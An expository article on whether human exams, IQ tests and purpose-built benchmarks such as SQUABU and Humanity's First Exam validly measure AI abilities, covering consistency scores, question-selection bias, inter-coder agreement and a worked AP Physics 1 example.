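Other "IQs" don't come from an intelligence test. According to VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026), the website AI IQ converts scores on 12 AI benchmarks to IQs using curves that its creator adjusted by hand. It then averages them within four areas, such as mathematics and programming, and averages the four results. In May 2026 this method gave GPT-5.5 an IQ of about 136. The number is on the usual IQ scale but isn't based on a norm group. One critic pointed out that GPT-5.5 failed half of ClockBench, a clock-reading test that an adult with an IQ of 136 would find easy.

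### Whether to keep, change or abandon the tests

*IQ Tests Are Not for Machines, Yet* (2012), by David Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo, argues that IQ tests rely on assumptions about the candidates that hold for people but may not hold for machines. A simple program that Dowe and Sanghi wrote in 2003 had already reached at least the human average on nine of twelve IQ tests from books and websites, yet nobody would call it as intelligent as an average person. Ohlsson and colleagues doubt that all of these tests had proper norms. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo preferred to derive tests from a mathematical definition of intelligence, which would not depend on a human norm group.

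François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains why tests known in advance are so vulnerable. If developers know what kind of task is coming, they can program a solution or give the system enormous amounts of practice, and the resulting skill is weak evidence of how well it would handle something new. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. He therefore wanted tests to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers had seen, and he created a set of coloured grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to meet that requirement. By this standard, the performance of Evans's program and of PERI, the robot that arranged Wechsler blocks with a ready-made algorithm, reflected the programmers' intelligence more than the systems'.

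Chollet's objection applies less clearly to a general-purpose model that nobody programmed to solve matrix puzzles. Such a model may still have had a lot of practice with them, and IQ scores are not adjusted for practice.

The main alternative to abandoning human tests is Bringsjord and Schimanski's plan to build systems that pass every established test. Ohlsson and colleagues saw their study as part of that plan. On their cautious interpretation, invariance between humans and machines matters less, because a researcher can compare two versions of ConceptNet on the same subtests, and see that both are bad at "why" questions, without deciding whether either has a mental age.

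Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks have driven progress because models usually keep the same ranking when researchers build a new version of a test. Sühr and colleagues agree that rankings are useful, but reply that scores can change a lot between versions and that the ranking is stable only among models trained on the same data. People and models have learned from very different experience, so a model that beats people on one test may lose to them on a similar one.

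They propose keeping the methods of psychology but writing new tests for AI models. Researchers would look for traits on which models actually differ, write items to measure those traits, and check the factor loadings in a sample of models. These researchers would have an advantage over psychologists because they can give the same model a question again with the answer options reordered, or control what the model has learned beforehand.

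The hardest part would be finding a norm group. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals and so weren't independent. Researchers also haven't agreed whether one model should count as an individual or a population, since it can answer as many different characters. The norms would also soon be out of date. The best model in Lott's first ranking, in March 2024, scored just above the human average, so almost every leading model of 2026 would score at the top of a scale normed on models from that month.

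## Tests written to be easy for people: SQUABU and Humanity's First Exam

Exam writers have no use for questions that every candidate can answer, so researchers who want to test machines on such questions have to write their own. Davis (2015) proposed two science tests made up of such questions in *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People*, which *AI Magazine* published in 2016. Google DeepMind released a larger test with a similar aim, Humanity's First Exam, on 24 November 2026.

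### Davis's proposal

Davis called his tests SQUABU, short for Science Questions Appraising Basic Understanding. SQUABU-Basic covers facts about the natural world that any ten-year-old in a developed country knows and that are too obvious for schools to teach. SQUABU-HighSchool is for students who have taken high school physics. Its questions connect chemistry and physics to laboratory equipment, the night sky or household situations. Davis chose these levels partly to contrast with the fourth-grade Regents exam and the SAT physics test. He published 20 sample questions for SQUABU-Basic and 30 for SQUABU-HighSchool.

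Davis chose the types of question by considering where programs in 2015 got their knowledge, which was mostly web text and large databases of facts. The databases often left out information about time. People seldom write down obvious causes and effects, such as that tearing a page out of one book does nothing to another copy. Programs also had trouble combining facts from separate sources. And nobody states online that an absurd scenario is impossible. Davis realized a program could learn to answer "impossible" to anything odd, so he added scenarios that are pointless but possible. For example, you can't get a tomato inside a whole watermelon without cutting or breaking the watermelon, but you can put a tomato on top of one.

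One sample question is about a Virginia farmer who died more than 200 years ago and had a dozen horses. The candidate has to say whether the horses are probably all dead, mostly dead, mostly alive or all alive. A program could look up how long horses live, but it would also need the facts that a lifespan runs from birth to death and that a man and his horse are both alive while he owns it.

In another question, George accidentally pours a little bleach into his milk, and the candidate must say whether he can drink the milk if he is careful not to swallow any of the bleach. The candidate has to combine three facts: bleach is a poison, poisons are dangerous even when diluted, and two liquids are hard to separate once they have mixed.

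The third example is from the higher level. Oxygen from a heated test tube bubbles into an upside-down beaker full of water, which stands in a basin of water. The candidate has to say what would change if the beaker had a hole in its base, which is at the top. The water would run out into the basin and air would replace it. Air pressing on the water in the basin holds up the water in the beaker, but with the hole, air also presses down from above. The question requires no calculation, but the candidate has to picture the apparatus.

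Davis was confident that programs of the time would easily solve at most a few of his questions. He wrote that he would not be very surprised if in ten years programs could handle questions like the one about the horses.

Those ten years ended in 2025. The 50 questions have been public all that time, so a model that answers them correctly may have seen them before. New questions of the same kinds are better evidence. *BrainBench* (2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 common-sense questions, each containing a trap. All eight models answered ten of the questions correctly every time, and none ever answered three others correctly. Models in early 2026 could therefore still fail text questions that look trivial, at least ones designed to trip them up. The researchers did not formally test the questions on people, so it is uncertain whether they really are trivial.

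### How DeepMind chose its questions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, started from failures that people had shared on social media after the release of new models. They collected 500 trial questions from such posts, public lists of failures and elementary exams, and sorted them into 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects or naming colours. Then they wrote new questions, called seeds, which had to meet three requirements:

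- The question tests a single ability, so that a failure points to a particular weakness.
- At least one of five models gets it wrong at least once in four attempts.
- Reviewers agree that it is simple to explain, that people can solve it without expertise, and that a leading model's failure on it would look absurd.

This left 321 seeds. The final exam uses 136 of them, each with three variations, for 544 prompts in families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. In one family, the model is shown a neon sign and must list the colour of the third letter of each word.

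The finished exam covers 20 abilities, and the number of families for each is relevant to what Davis expected. Only two families are about cause and effect, and four are about common sense and basic physics. This may be because failures on such questions have become hard to find, or because the researchers looked harder for failures elsewhere.

On the other hand, three families involve basic arithmetic and eight involve manipulating symbols by fixed rules. Davis had listed exact calculation as easy for computers, but he had in mind programs of 2015 that find a formula and compute with it. The models taking this exam had to answer without running any code, and what is hard for a machine depends on how it works.

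### What the scores mean

Eighteen models took the exam. They answered each prompt six times, and the researchers calculated several scores from the answers.

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Pass@1 | Share of single answers that are correct |
| Family pass@4 | Share of families that the model solves at least once in four attempts |
| Family pass⁴ | Share of families in which all 16 answers are correct, four for each of the four prompts |
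| Family Reliability Gap | Family pass@4 minus family pass⁴ |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4. On family pass⁴, the main score, they averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

Astra solved every family at least once, so its 7.6-point gap comes entirely from inconsistency. Rojas (2026) wrote in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that roughly one in thirteen easy questions trips up the best model on repeated tries. But the 7.6% is the share of families in which Astra failed at least once in 16 attempts. It got 97.8% of individual attempts right, so it failed about one in 45.

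The difference between four attempts and six allows for partial credit. Kelly and colleagues build on an earlier consistency measure by Yao and colleagues, who estimate the chance of k correct answers in a row from c correct answers in n attempts:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If a model is right five times out of six, there are 15 ways to choose four of its attempts, and only five of them leave out the mistake. The estimate is 5/15, or one third. If the exam applies this formula to each prompt, one mistake among a family's 24 answers removes two thirds of the family's credit.

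### Why consistency is harder, and by how much

Suppose that a model has a 97% chance of getting each answer right and that its answers are independent, so that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that four answers are all right is

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89

For 16 answers, it is 61%. By the same calculation, Astra's 97.8% on single attempts would give a family pass⁴ of about 70%. Its actual score was 92.4%, so the independence assumption is wrong here.

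It fails because some questions are harder for a model than others, and mistakes are concentrated on the hard ones. The table shows three models that each average 97% on 100 questions.

| How the mistakes are spread | Single attempts | Four right in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 97% chance on every question | 97% | 89% |
| Always right on 94 questions, right half the time on six | 97% | 94% |
| Always right on 97 questions, always wrong on three | 97% | 97% |

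Repeated attempts don't help the third model, because the quality of its answers is the same every time. A user could learn to avoid the three questions. The first model is more troublesome, since any of its answers might be wrong. Both models have the same pass@1, so the consistency score shows a difference between them that a single attempt can't.

Results within a family also depend on each other. A model that misjudges which letter is third in one neon sign will probably do so in the next, because the variations share the same logic. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the researchers calculated their margins of error by resampling whole families instead of single prompts, presumably for this reason. With 136 families, the margins are fairly wide. If each family counts as either passed or failed, the 95% Wilson interval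 for Astra's 92.4% runs from about 87% to 96%.

The same caution applies to warnings about AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Rojas writes that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. An agent with 97% accuracy per step would fail most tasks of 23 or more steps if its errors were independent and it had no chance to correct them. It would do better on most tasks if its mistakes were concentrated on a few kinds of step, or if it checked its own work.

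### Where the mistakes were

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths account for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for another 23%.

The high share of visual mistakes is partly to be expected, because 316 of the exam's 544 prompts (58%) include an image. If visual mistakes made up 73% of the total and every other mistake was on a text prompt, models failed about twice as often on prompts with an image as on those without. The ratio is higher if some of the other mistakes were also on prompts with images. Vision was the bigger weakness, but the exact percentage depends on the exam's mix of questions.

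Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture may reason correctly from the wrong number.

### Choosing questions that models fail

Because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had caused a failure, the exam isn't a fair sample of easy questions. The filter was mild, since one wrong answer out of twenty (five models with four attempts each) was enough to keep a question. A question that every model answers correctly 99% of the time would have an 18% chance of getting through. But questions that models often get wrong nearly always get through, so they are overrepresented.

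Suppose researchers draft 1,000 easy questions. Models have a 99.9% chance of correctly answering each of 900 questions and an 80% chance on each of the other 100, so the overall failure rate is about 2%. The filter would keep about 18 of the 900 questions and 99 of the 100. The same models would fail about 17% of the time on the remaining 117. Anyone who took 17% as the failure rate for easy questions would overstate that rate eightfold.

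For the same reason, Astra probably fails more often on the exam than on easy questions in general. The difference should be smaller than in the example, because the five models in the filter were older than Astra, and Astra may not share all their weaknesses.

Humanity's Last Exam, the collection of very hard questions, had a much stricter filter, as its organizers rejected any question that a leading model could answer. This made low first scores almost certain. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026).

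A filter can also favour some developers. DeepMind's filter used two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models inherit weaknesses from older ones by the same developer, the exam may contain more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models took the first two places. Rojas's news report emphasises that Google's own models didn't lead. That counts against deliberate favouritism, but the filter may still have given OpenAI a small accidental advantage.

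*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, shows how to check for this. It kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer, then compared 15 models from those families with three general-purpose models from other developers. A similar comparison on DeepMind's exam would need several models from developers whose models weren't used to filter the questions.

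The exaggeration may continue as the exam changes. DeepMind is running a public competition until 15 December, with $50,000 in prizes, to find more everyday questions that current models get wrong. If DeepMind adds these to the exam and drops questions that have become too easy, scores could stay level while models improve. To measure progress, researchers would have to keep an old version unchanged and report it separately. DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 prompts private, which should help such a version stay useful for longer.

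### Whether people find the questions easy

A test of common knowledge needs evidence that the knowledge is common. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly and the raters averaged 90.8%. If that average is for the final questions, all four raters answered about 63% of them correctly, and exactly one rater was wrong on each of the other 37%.

The best models seem to have done better than the raters on single attempts, but the comparison is loose because the models also answered the variations. The raters' figure can't be compared with the main score. If mistakes were independent, someone with a 90.8% chance of getting each question right would get all four prompts in a family right only 68% of the time, even with one attempt at each. People's mistakes may cluster as models' do, but nobody can tell from an average over single attempts.

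Some of the raters' mistakes may come from carelessness and some from unclear questions. One public prompt requires counting the coffee mugs without steam "in the forefront" of a picture, and people could disagree about where the forefront ends. Wrong answer keys are probably a smaller problem, at least for the leading models, since the top five matched the key at least once in every family.

SQUABU has even less evidence of how well people would do. Davis was sure that fourth-graders would do well on the basic questions, but said he was much less confident that high school students would do well on the harder ones.

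He also thought it was not very difficult to write correct questions, but at least one of his own has a problem. The question is whether anyone on earth ever sees a lunar eclipse at noon. The intended answer is presumably no, because the moon is opposite the sun during a lunar eclipse, so it is normally below the horizon at midday. But in the far north in midwinter, the sun stays below the horizon at noon and a full moon stays above it, so someone there could see the eclipse. A candidate who knew this could lose the mark for answering yes, much as extra knowledge could lose the mark on the bicycle question in the Regents exam.

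In another question, 10 grams of water evaporate completely inside a sealed barrel that weighs 1 kilogram when empty. At room temperature, a cubic metre of air can hold only about 17 grams of water vapour, so the barrel would have to hold nearly 600 litres. The answer is still correct, because nothing leaves the barrel, so its weight doesn't change. But the description would fail the standard that Davis applied to the Regents exam.

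### Who decides what counts as common sense

Clark and Etzioni objected that made-up questions reflect their writers' own idea of common sense, and the same objection can be made against both tests. They noted that critics had already made this complaint about the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Davis helped design.

Davis thought that borrowing human exams would distort results more. His reply mainly addresses researchers who choose problems to suit their own methods. It doesn't fully answer Clark and Etzioni's objection, because a researcher with no program to promote can still have a narrow idea of common sense.

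Humanity's First Exam gives their objection some support. Davis and the DeepMind researchers both set out to write questions that are easy for people and hard for machines, but they produced very different tests. Davis wanted the difficulty to come from common sense and, as far as possible, not from reading images. Most of DeepMind's prompts have images, and few are about common sense in Davis's sense. The difference is due partly to eleven years of progress in AI and partly to the authors' choices, such as DeepMind's requirement that a failure look absurd, which favours the sort of mistake that people share online.

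Neither set therefore represents common sense as a whole. Each can still show that a model has a particular weakness, such as miscounting mugs in a picture. A biased choice of questions matters little for this purpose, because the weakness is real even if the questions aren't a fair sample of everyday life.

### How much the omission still matters

The omission that Davis described in 2014 now matters less for text questions about everyday facts. The best models of late 2026 rarely fail such questions, even when researchers look for failures, though *BrainBench* shows that well-designed trick questions still caused the models of early 2026 to fail.

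Besides obvious facts, exams also leave out basic abilities that examiners can assume students have, but that current models have only most of the time. An examiner has no reason to ask a student to count the same four mugs four times, because a student who can count them once can do it again. A physics examiner doesn't need to check whether students can see which of two lines is longer before asking them to interpret a graph.

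A physics exam with only one question about reading a dial usually won't reveal this kind of weakness. A model that misreads the dial one time in six has an 83% chance of answering that question correctly, but only a 48% chance of reading the dial correctly four times in a row.

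## How to examine a test before adopting it

The table compares the tests discussed so far, using the kind of check that Davis recommended.

| Test | Original purpose | What the items call on | What AI trials left out or changed | What a score supports | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Physics | Support university applications | Textbook physics, mostly without arithmetic | Davis read the questions but ran no program | Command of a one-year school course | Few questions use everyday knowledge |
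| New York science exams | Assess pupils in school science | Elementary science, often in everyday settings | Diagrams, written answers and laboratory tasks | Skill at text-only multiple-choice questions | Word associations can lead to the right answer |
| Gaokao | Select university students | School subjects, from easy to very hard | Some images | Performance on a new paper, if the model is older than the paper | The total may not show which questions a model will miss |
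| US bar exam | License lawyers | Legal rules, essays and short practical tasks | Trained markers and official scaling | Whether a model reaches the pass mark | Candidates don't have to find the facts or the law |
| US medical exam | License doctors | Choosing the best option for a described patient | Usually the official exam itself, which MedQA replaced | Medical knowledge, with options to choose from | No patient to question or advise |
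| Intelligence tests | Rank people against others of their age | Vocabulary, everyday facts or pattern puzzles | Nonverbal parts, or the pictures | Skill at that kind of question | An IQ may not mean the same for a machine |
| SQUABU | Show what basic knowledge machines lack | Facts too obvious to teach | No formal trial | Particular weaknesses | No human results |
| Humanity's First Exam | Find everyday tasks that models fail | Mostly looking, counting and following rules | Running code | Reliability on narrow tasks | The makers chose questions that models had failed |

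A researcher can find most of these gaps by reading the questions and the rules of the trial before running any model.

### From an aim to a count

The first step is to write the research aim as a claim that a high score should support. "This test measures scientific reasoning" is too vague, because nobody could say what would count against it. "A system that scores above 90% can plan a simple experiment" is better, because someone could ask such a system to plan an experiment and find that it can't.

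Benchmarks often have vague aims. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of these definitions were of concepts that researchers define in conflicting ways or don't define clearly.

If the ability has parts, Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part separately. A list of abilities that is not based only on studies of people can help identify the parts. OECD's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* lists 14: memory, sensorimotor interaction, visual processing, auditory processing, attention and search, planning, comprehension and expression, communication, emotion and self-control, navigation, learning and abstraction, quantitative and logical reasoning, understanding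 other minds, and judging one's own abilities. The list separates two abilities if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. Lists based on people can merge such abilities because people who have one usually have the other.

The next step is to obtain real items and the rules for marking them. A practice book may match an exam's topics well but differ in other ways. Without the marking rules, nobody can tell how much of the score depends on the ability in question.

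Two people should then code every item independently, recording whether it calls on the ability. They should report how often they agreed before they discuss their differences. Percent agreement looks too good when few items qualify, so a better measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how many items each coder marked. The two imagined coders of the SAT physics paper agreed on 92% of the questions, but pₑ is 0.81, so κ is only 0.58.

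Even experts with written instructions disagree a good deal. Bean and colleagues had 46 of their papers coded twice and report an average kappa of 0.52. They used a different version, which assumes that chance agreement is one divided by the number of categories. For a yes-or-no question, 0.52 corresponds to agreement on 76% of papers. (That version would give 0.84 for the SAT example, so it is a poor choice when one answer is rare.)

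The next step is to measure how much of the test is relevant to the claim, counting marks rather than questions if some questions carry more marks than others. The relevant questions should also vary enough to support the claim. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

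### Checking the questions

Someone who knows the subject should answer the questions without seeing the key, then look into every answer that differs from it. The checker should review not only the questions that the key says a strong model got wrong but also a sample of those it says the model got right, because corrections to the first group can only raise the model's score.

The next step is to look for ways to reach the answer without the ability being tested. On the SAT physics paper, five questions called for symbolic algebra, but Davis noticed that three could be answered by checking the units and eliminating options, and a fourth by qualitative reasoning and elimination. Some shortcuts are easier to find by experiment, such as hiding the question, removing the options or changing a detail that should alter the answer.

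A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed required a structured format such as JSON, which is difficult for some models. They suggest testing the format separately or allowing another try.

### Running the trial and reading the score

Before the trial, evaluators should record the time limit, the number of attempts, the permitted tools and any excluded items, with the share of marks those items carry. Even small choices about these conditions can affect scores. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and its developers gave their model a calculator because they wanted to measure reasoning. Bean and colleagues would have built the calculator into the benchmark, so that scores don't depend on who sets up the trial.

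The work people do to support the AI system also belongs in the record. According to the OECD chapter, comparisons between people and AI often ignore human labour such as labelling data. For example, the Todai Robot team labelled the structure of the exam papers for its programs.

Evaluators can guard against contamination by checking when the questions and answers became public and when each model came out. If the test is old, they can write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores.

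The best scale for reporting a score depends on the claim the score is meant to support. A pass mark suits a licensing exam, and a simple percentage with its margin of error suits most other aims. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A percentile is useful only if the reader knows who is in the norm group. The OECD chapter recommends scales that don't depend on any population. If that isn't possible, it recommends comparing a system with the whole spread of human results, because researchers often use the human average as the threshold for "human-level" performance, which is misleading.

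The last step is to compare the scores with performance on the task that matters. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and 31% included a comparison with a more realistic setting. After IBM's Watson program won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, IBM put great effort into adapting it to other uses, but Davis found the published results unimpressive.

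A correlation between test scores and performance on the real task can mislead if the models differ greatly in size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, but it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict. In a factor model, which tries to explain many scores by a few underlying abilities, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. Size accounted for nearly half of that factor's variation, so the factor partly reflected size, although a similar factor in people might be taken for general intelligence.

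Kearns proposed a better model, in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with some measurement error. With this model, Kearns found three factors instead of one dominant factor, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns credits this to including size, but the new model also used an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same shares, so the curve was probably responsible. The new model also predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than the main alternative, with an average squared error of 1.16 compared with 1.47. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

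The method shows why a researcher should check whether a correlation holds among models of similar size, but it can't yet establish that a benchmark is valid. This check is difficult for the leading models because their developers seldom publish model sizes.

### Four possible decisions

A test is worth adopting if nearly all the marks depend on the ability and the other checks go well. If only some items fit but there are plenty of them, those items are worth adopting and reporting separately. If the relevant items are good but too few or too narrow, they need to be supplemented with new ones. The test is unsuitable if its items don't involve the ability, or if candidates can easily answer them without using it.

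The decision to adopt a test applies to one claim about a model at a time. A researcher could adopt the bar exam to find out whether a model reaches the pass mark but reject it as a test of whether the model can handle a client's case.

A researcher who rejects a test can use tasks other than exams. Davis suggests understanding equipment manuals, reasoning about variations on a physical situation and guiding robots. These tasks are harder to score, but he would rather measure the right problem imperfectly than use a test that measures the wrong one.

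Bean and colleagues turned their eight recommendations into a checklist that covers many of the same points: define the ability, measure only that, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused material, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse the errors and justify the benchmark's validity. They don't expect every benchmark to follow every recommendation, but they ask researchers to explain any they skip. The advice is sensible, though the review did not test whether benchmarks that follow it predict real performance better.

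### A worked example: AP Physics 1

Advanced Placement (AP) exams let American high school students earn university credit. Davis cites a 2004 AI system by Barker and colleagues that more or less earned a passing 3 on two sections of the chemistry exam. Suppose a researcher wants to use AP Physics 1 to support the claim that a high-scoring system can plan a simple experiment and interpret the results.

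According to the College Board's *AP Physics 1* (2024), the official course and exam description, the exam lasts three hours. Forty multiple-choice questions make up half of the score and four written questions the other half. The third written question is always about an experiment. The description lists "create experimental procedures" as a skill that the multiple-choice section doesn't test.

A researcher who reads only the table of skills could easily overestimate the coverage. The table assigns 35% to 45% of the written section to "Scientific Questioning and Argumentation", but that category includes any claim or justification based on a physical law. The word "experiment" can also mislead. In one sample question, students roll a disk down a ramp in "Experiment 1" and slide a block of ice in "Experiment 2", but the candidate only has to analyse the motion.

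The marking rules give a more accurate count. The College Board's scoring guidelines, *AP Physics 1* (2025), allot 40 marks to the four written questions, including ten for the experiment. Students had to find the mass of a block by hanging it from a pivoted metre stick held up by a spring scale, and then analyse data from a second experiment.

| Part of the experimental question | Marks |
|---|---|
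| Describe a workable procedure | 1 |
| Reduce the uncertainty | 1 |
| Choose what to plot | 1 |
| Explain how the slope gives the unknown mass | 1 |
| Choose the vertical axis for the second experiment | 1 |
| Label the axis, plot the points and draw a line | 3 |
| Relate the slope to the mass of the metre stick | 1 |
| Calculate that mass | 1 |

A strict coder might count only the first four marks, which are for planning, while a looser one might count all ten. They would agree on 34 of the 40 written marks, or 85%, but their kappa would be only 0.5. The stated claim covers both planning and interpretation, so a reasonable compromise is to count everything except the three marks for drawing the graph. The next table shows how much this choice matters, assuming that each multiple-choice question is worth one mark and that none of these questions counts.

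| What counts | Marks out of 80 | Score of a system that fails all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 4 | 95% |
| Planning and interpretation | 7 | 91% |
| The whole question | 10 | 88% |

Between 5% and 10% of the multiple-choice questions ask for a justification, which could involve experimental data. Two of the description's 15 sample questions have this label, and both depend on physical principles. Even if all such questions on a real exam used data, they would add only two to four marks.

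The College Board's *AP Physics 1* (2026), the newest set of written questions, has a good experimental problem. A block slides down a curved ramp without friction and continues onto a rough horizontal surface. Students have only a metre stick and must find the coefficient of kinetic friction, μ, which measures how strongly the surface slows the block. They can vary the release height h and measure the distance D that the block slides along the surface. Friction uses up all the energy that the block gained from its fall, so

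mgh = μmgD

where m is the block's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Both cancel, leaving h = μD. A graph of height against distance is therefore a straight line with slope μ, and nobody has to weigh the block. To find this plan, a candidate has to see what the equipment can measure and why the unknown mass doesn't matter.

But the question also gives candidates a lot of help. It tells them that a straight-line graph will solve the problem, then asks in turn what to measure, how to reduce uncertainty, what to plot and what the graph means. The sample question in the official description, about the density of a liquid, asks for the same four things in nearly the same words. A system that has learned this pattern doesn't have to decide how to approach an experiment.

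A student can earn one mark with a stock phrase. The College Board's *AP Physics 1* (2025), a set of marked student answers with commentary, includes a student who earned the mark for reducing uncertainty by proposing to repeat a measurement three to five times, without having described a workable procedure. Another student plotted the wrong quantity and still earned all three marks for drawing the graph.

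The second half of the 2026 question has a less obvious weakness. A block starts from rest on a rough ramp at 30°, and a table gives its speed v after it has slid various distances d. The question supplies the relationship

v² = 2gd(sin 30° − μ cos 30°)

and candidates plot v² against d, draw a line and use its slope s to calculate μ:

μ = (sin 30° − s/2g) / cos 30°

A standard line of best fit through the five points has a slope s of about 0.47 m/s², which gives μ = 0.55. The slope hardly affects the answer, because s/2g is only 0.024 while sin 30° is 0.5. A slope twice as large would give 0.52. A candidate who plotted v instead of v² by mistake and used the same formula would get 0.54, and one who ignored the data and assumed a slope of zero would get 0.58. In 2025 markers accepted values from 0.90 to 1.15 kg when the example answer was 1.0 kg. If they allowed similar leeway in 2026, all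 of these answers would be accepted. Automatically marking only the final number would therefore give almost no evidence of whether a model can analyse data.

The evaluator also has to set the test conditions. Students may use a calculator and a list of equations, so a model should have both. Students draw their graph on a printed grid, but a model might write a program to draw it. The three marks for drawing would then measure a different skill, which is another reason to leave them out.

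The College Board's *AP Physics 1* web page offers the written questions from the past three years to everyone but restricts older practice questions to authorised teachers. Real questions are therefore easy to get, but a model released late in 2026 may have trained on them.

The College Board's *AP Physics 1 Scoring Statistics* (2025) gives student results for each question. Students averaged 4.93 out of 10 on the 2025 experiment question, about the same percentage as on two of the other three. The figures don't separate planning from drawing, so they can't be used to compare a model's planning with that of students.

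The overall AP grade, from 1 to 5, would be the wrong scale because so little of it comes from the experiment. Its meaning may also shift between years. The chief reader reported that 10.2% of 164,481 students got a 5 in 2024 (Utter, 2024). The College Board has since introduced a new method of setting AP scores, which three University of California committees examined in *New College Board Scoring System for Advanced Placement (AP) Exams* (University of California Academic Senate, 2026). Reporting the planning and interpretation marks directly is safer.

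The exam leaves out much of what makes experiments difficult. In the 2026 question, somebody else has chosen the problem and the equipment, the equipment always works, no result is surprising, and no second cause gets mixed up with the first. Of the abilities on the OECD list, the question requires comprehension, planning, quantitative reasoning and some visual processing. Running the experiment would also require sensorimotor skills, attention and the judgment to notice that something has gone wrong. The exam can leave these out partly because every AP Physics course must include laboratory work, according to the College Board's *AP Physics 1* course page, but a model hasn't taken such a course.

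The right decision here is to supplement the test. Its experimental questions test real planning and have public marking rules and examples, but one paper has only seven relevant marks, all for two experiments with similar equipment. A model with full marks would have a 95% Wilson interval from about 65% to 100%, and even this interval assumes that the marks are independent. Many leading models would probably get full marks, since they do so well on university physics exams.

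New questions could leave out the hints and add complications. For example, suppose the students release the block from a greater height each time, while every run polishes the surface a little. The block slides farther for two reasons, and the graph can't separate them. A candidate who notices the problem might suggest using the heights in random order and repeating the first one at the end. To compare the scores with the real task, students could carry out the models' plans in a school laboratory and see which give results close to a carefully measured value.

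### When an existing exam has an advantage

Producing seven usable marks in the AP example took a lot of work. Even so, each of the four advantages Davis lists for existing exams is real in some cases.

The first reason to use an existing test is that nobody has to write the questions. Davis calls this the "argument from laziness" and doubts that serious researchers can avoid writing their own. He notes that nobody in computational linguistics would propose judging language programs by their scores on the English SAT. Bean and colleagues also prefer new material, because reuse limits the researcher's control and makes contamination more likely.

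Adopting an existing test saves work if most of its items fit the aim, or if the study is a quick pilot. It can also save work when the answers are hard to mark. For AP Physics, the College Board has already written detailed marking rules and explained how they apply to actual answers, which would take a small research team a long time.

The second advantage is that the test is independent of the developers. Davis expects researchers' own tests to distort results less than human exams do. He mentions machine translation as a possible exception, because he had heard the argument that the near-universal use of a single score, BLEU, had distorted research in that field.

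Questions written by outsiders are most valuable when the people running the test would gain from a good result, such as a company comparing its product with its competitors'. But the company still chooses the exam, the prompts and the questions to leave out, and it could try several exams and publish only the best result. Outside questions are therefore much more valuable if the company announces these choices in advance.

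The third argument is that test makers have checked the questions and recorded how people did on them. Davis replies that some faulty questions remain and that the human results are of little use for evaluating AI.

He overstates the second point. Only human results can show whether his own SQUABU questions are easy for people, or whether the same questions are hard for people and models. Both checks require results for each question, like those Brazil publishes for its entrance exam, not just an average total.

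The OECD chapter supports Davis's general scepticism. It gives six reasons not to use human tests directly for AI, starting with the lack of measurement invariance. It also says that many AI systems are only components, and that the system that does well on one test is usually not the one that does well on another. These two reasons are much weaker today because the same general-purpose model can take a law exam, a physics exam and an IQ test. The remaining three still apply. Developers can build a system for a particular test, human and machine abilities overlap only partly, and humans and machines use very different resources.

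Public understanding is the fourth advantage, and the only one Davis considers serious. People are more likely to care that a program passed the SAT than that it passed a set of very easy questions written by its own developers. But they may also read too much into the result, as headline writers did with ConceptNet. Davis pointed out that four-year-olds can make up stories, chat, invent words and learn language very quickly, none of which ConceptNet could do.

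A standardized test makes results easy to understand, which helps when the short version of a result is also accurate. "The model reached the pass mark on the bar exam" claims no more than the score supports, but "The model got an A in eighth-grade science" overstates Aristo's result, because the grade was based on about a quarter of the questions.
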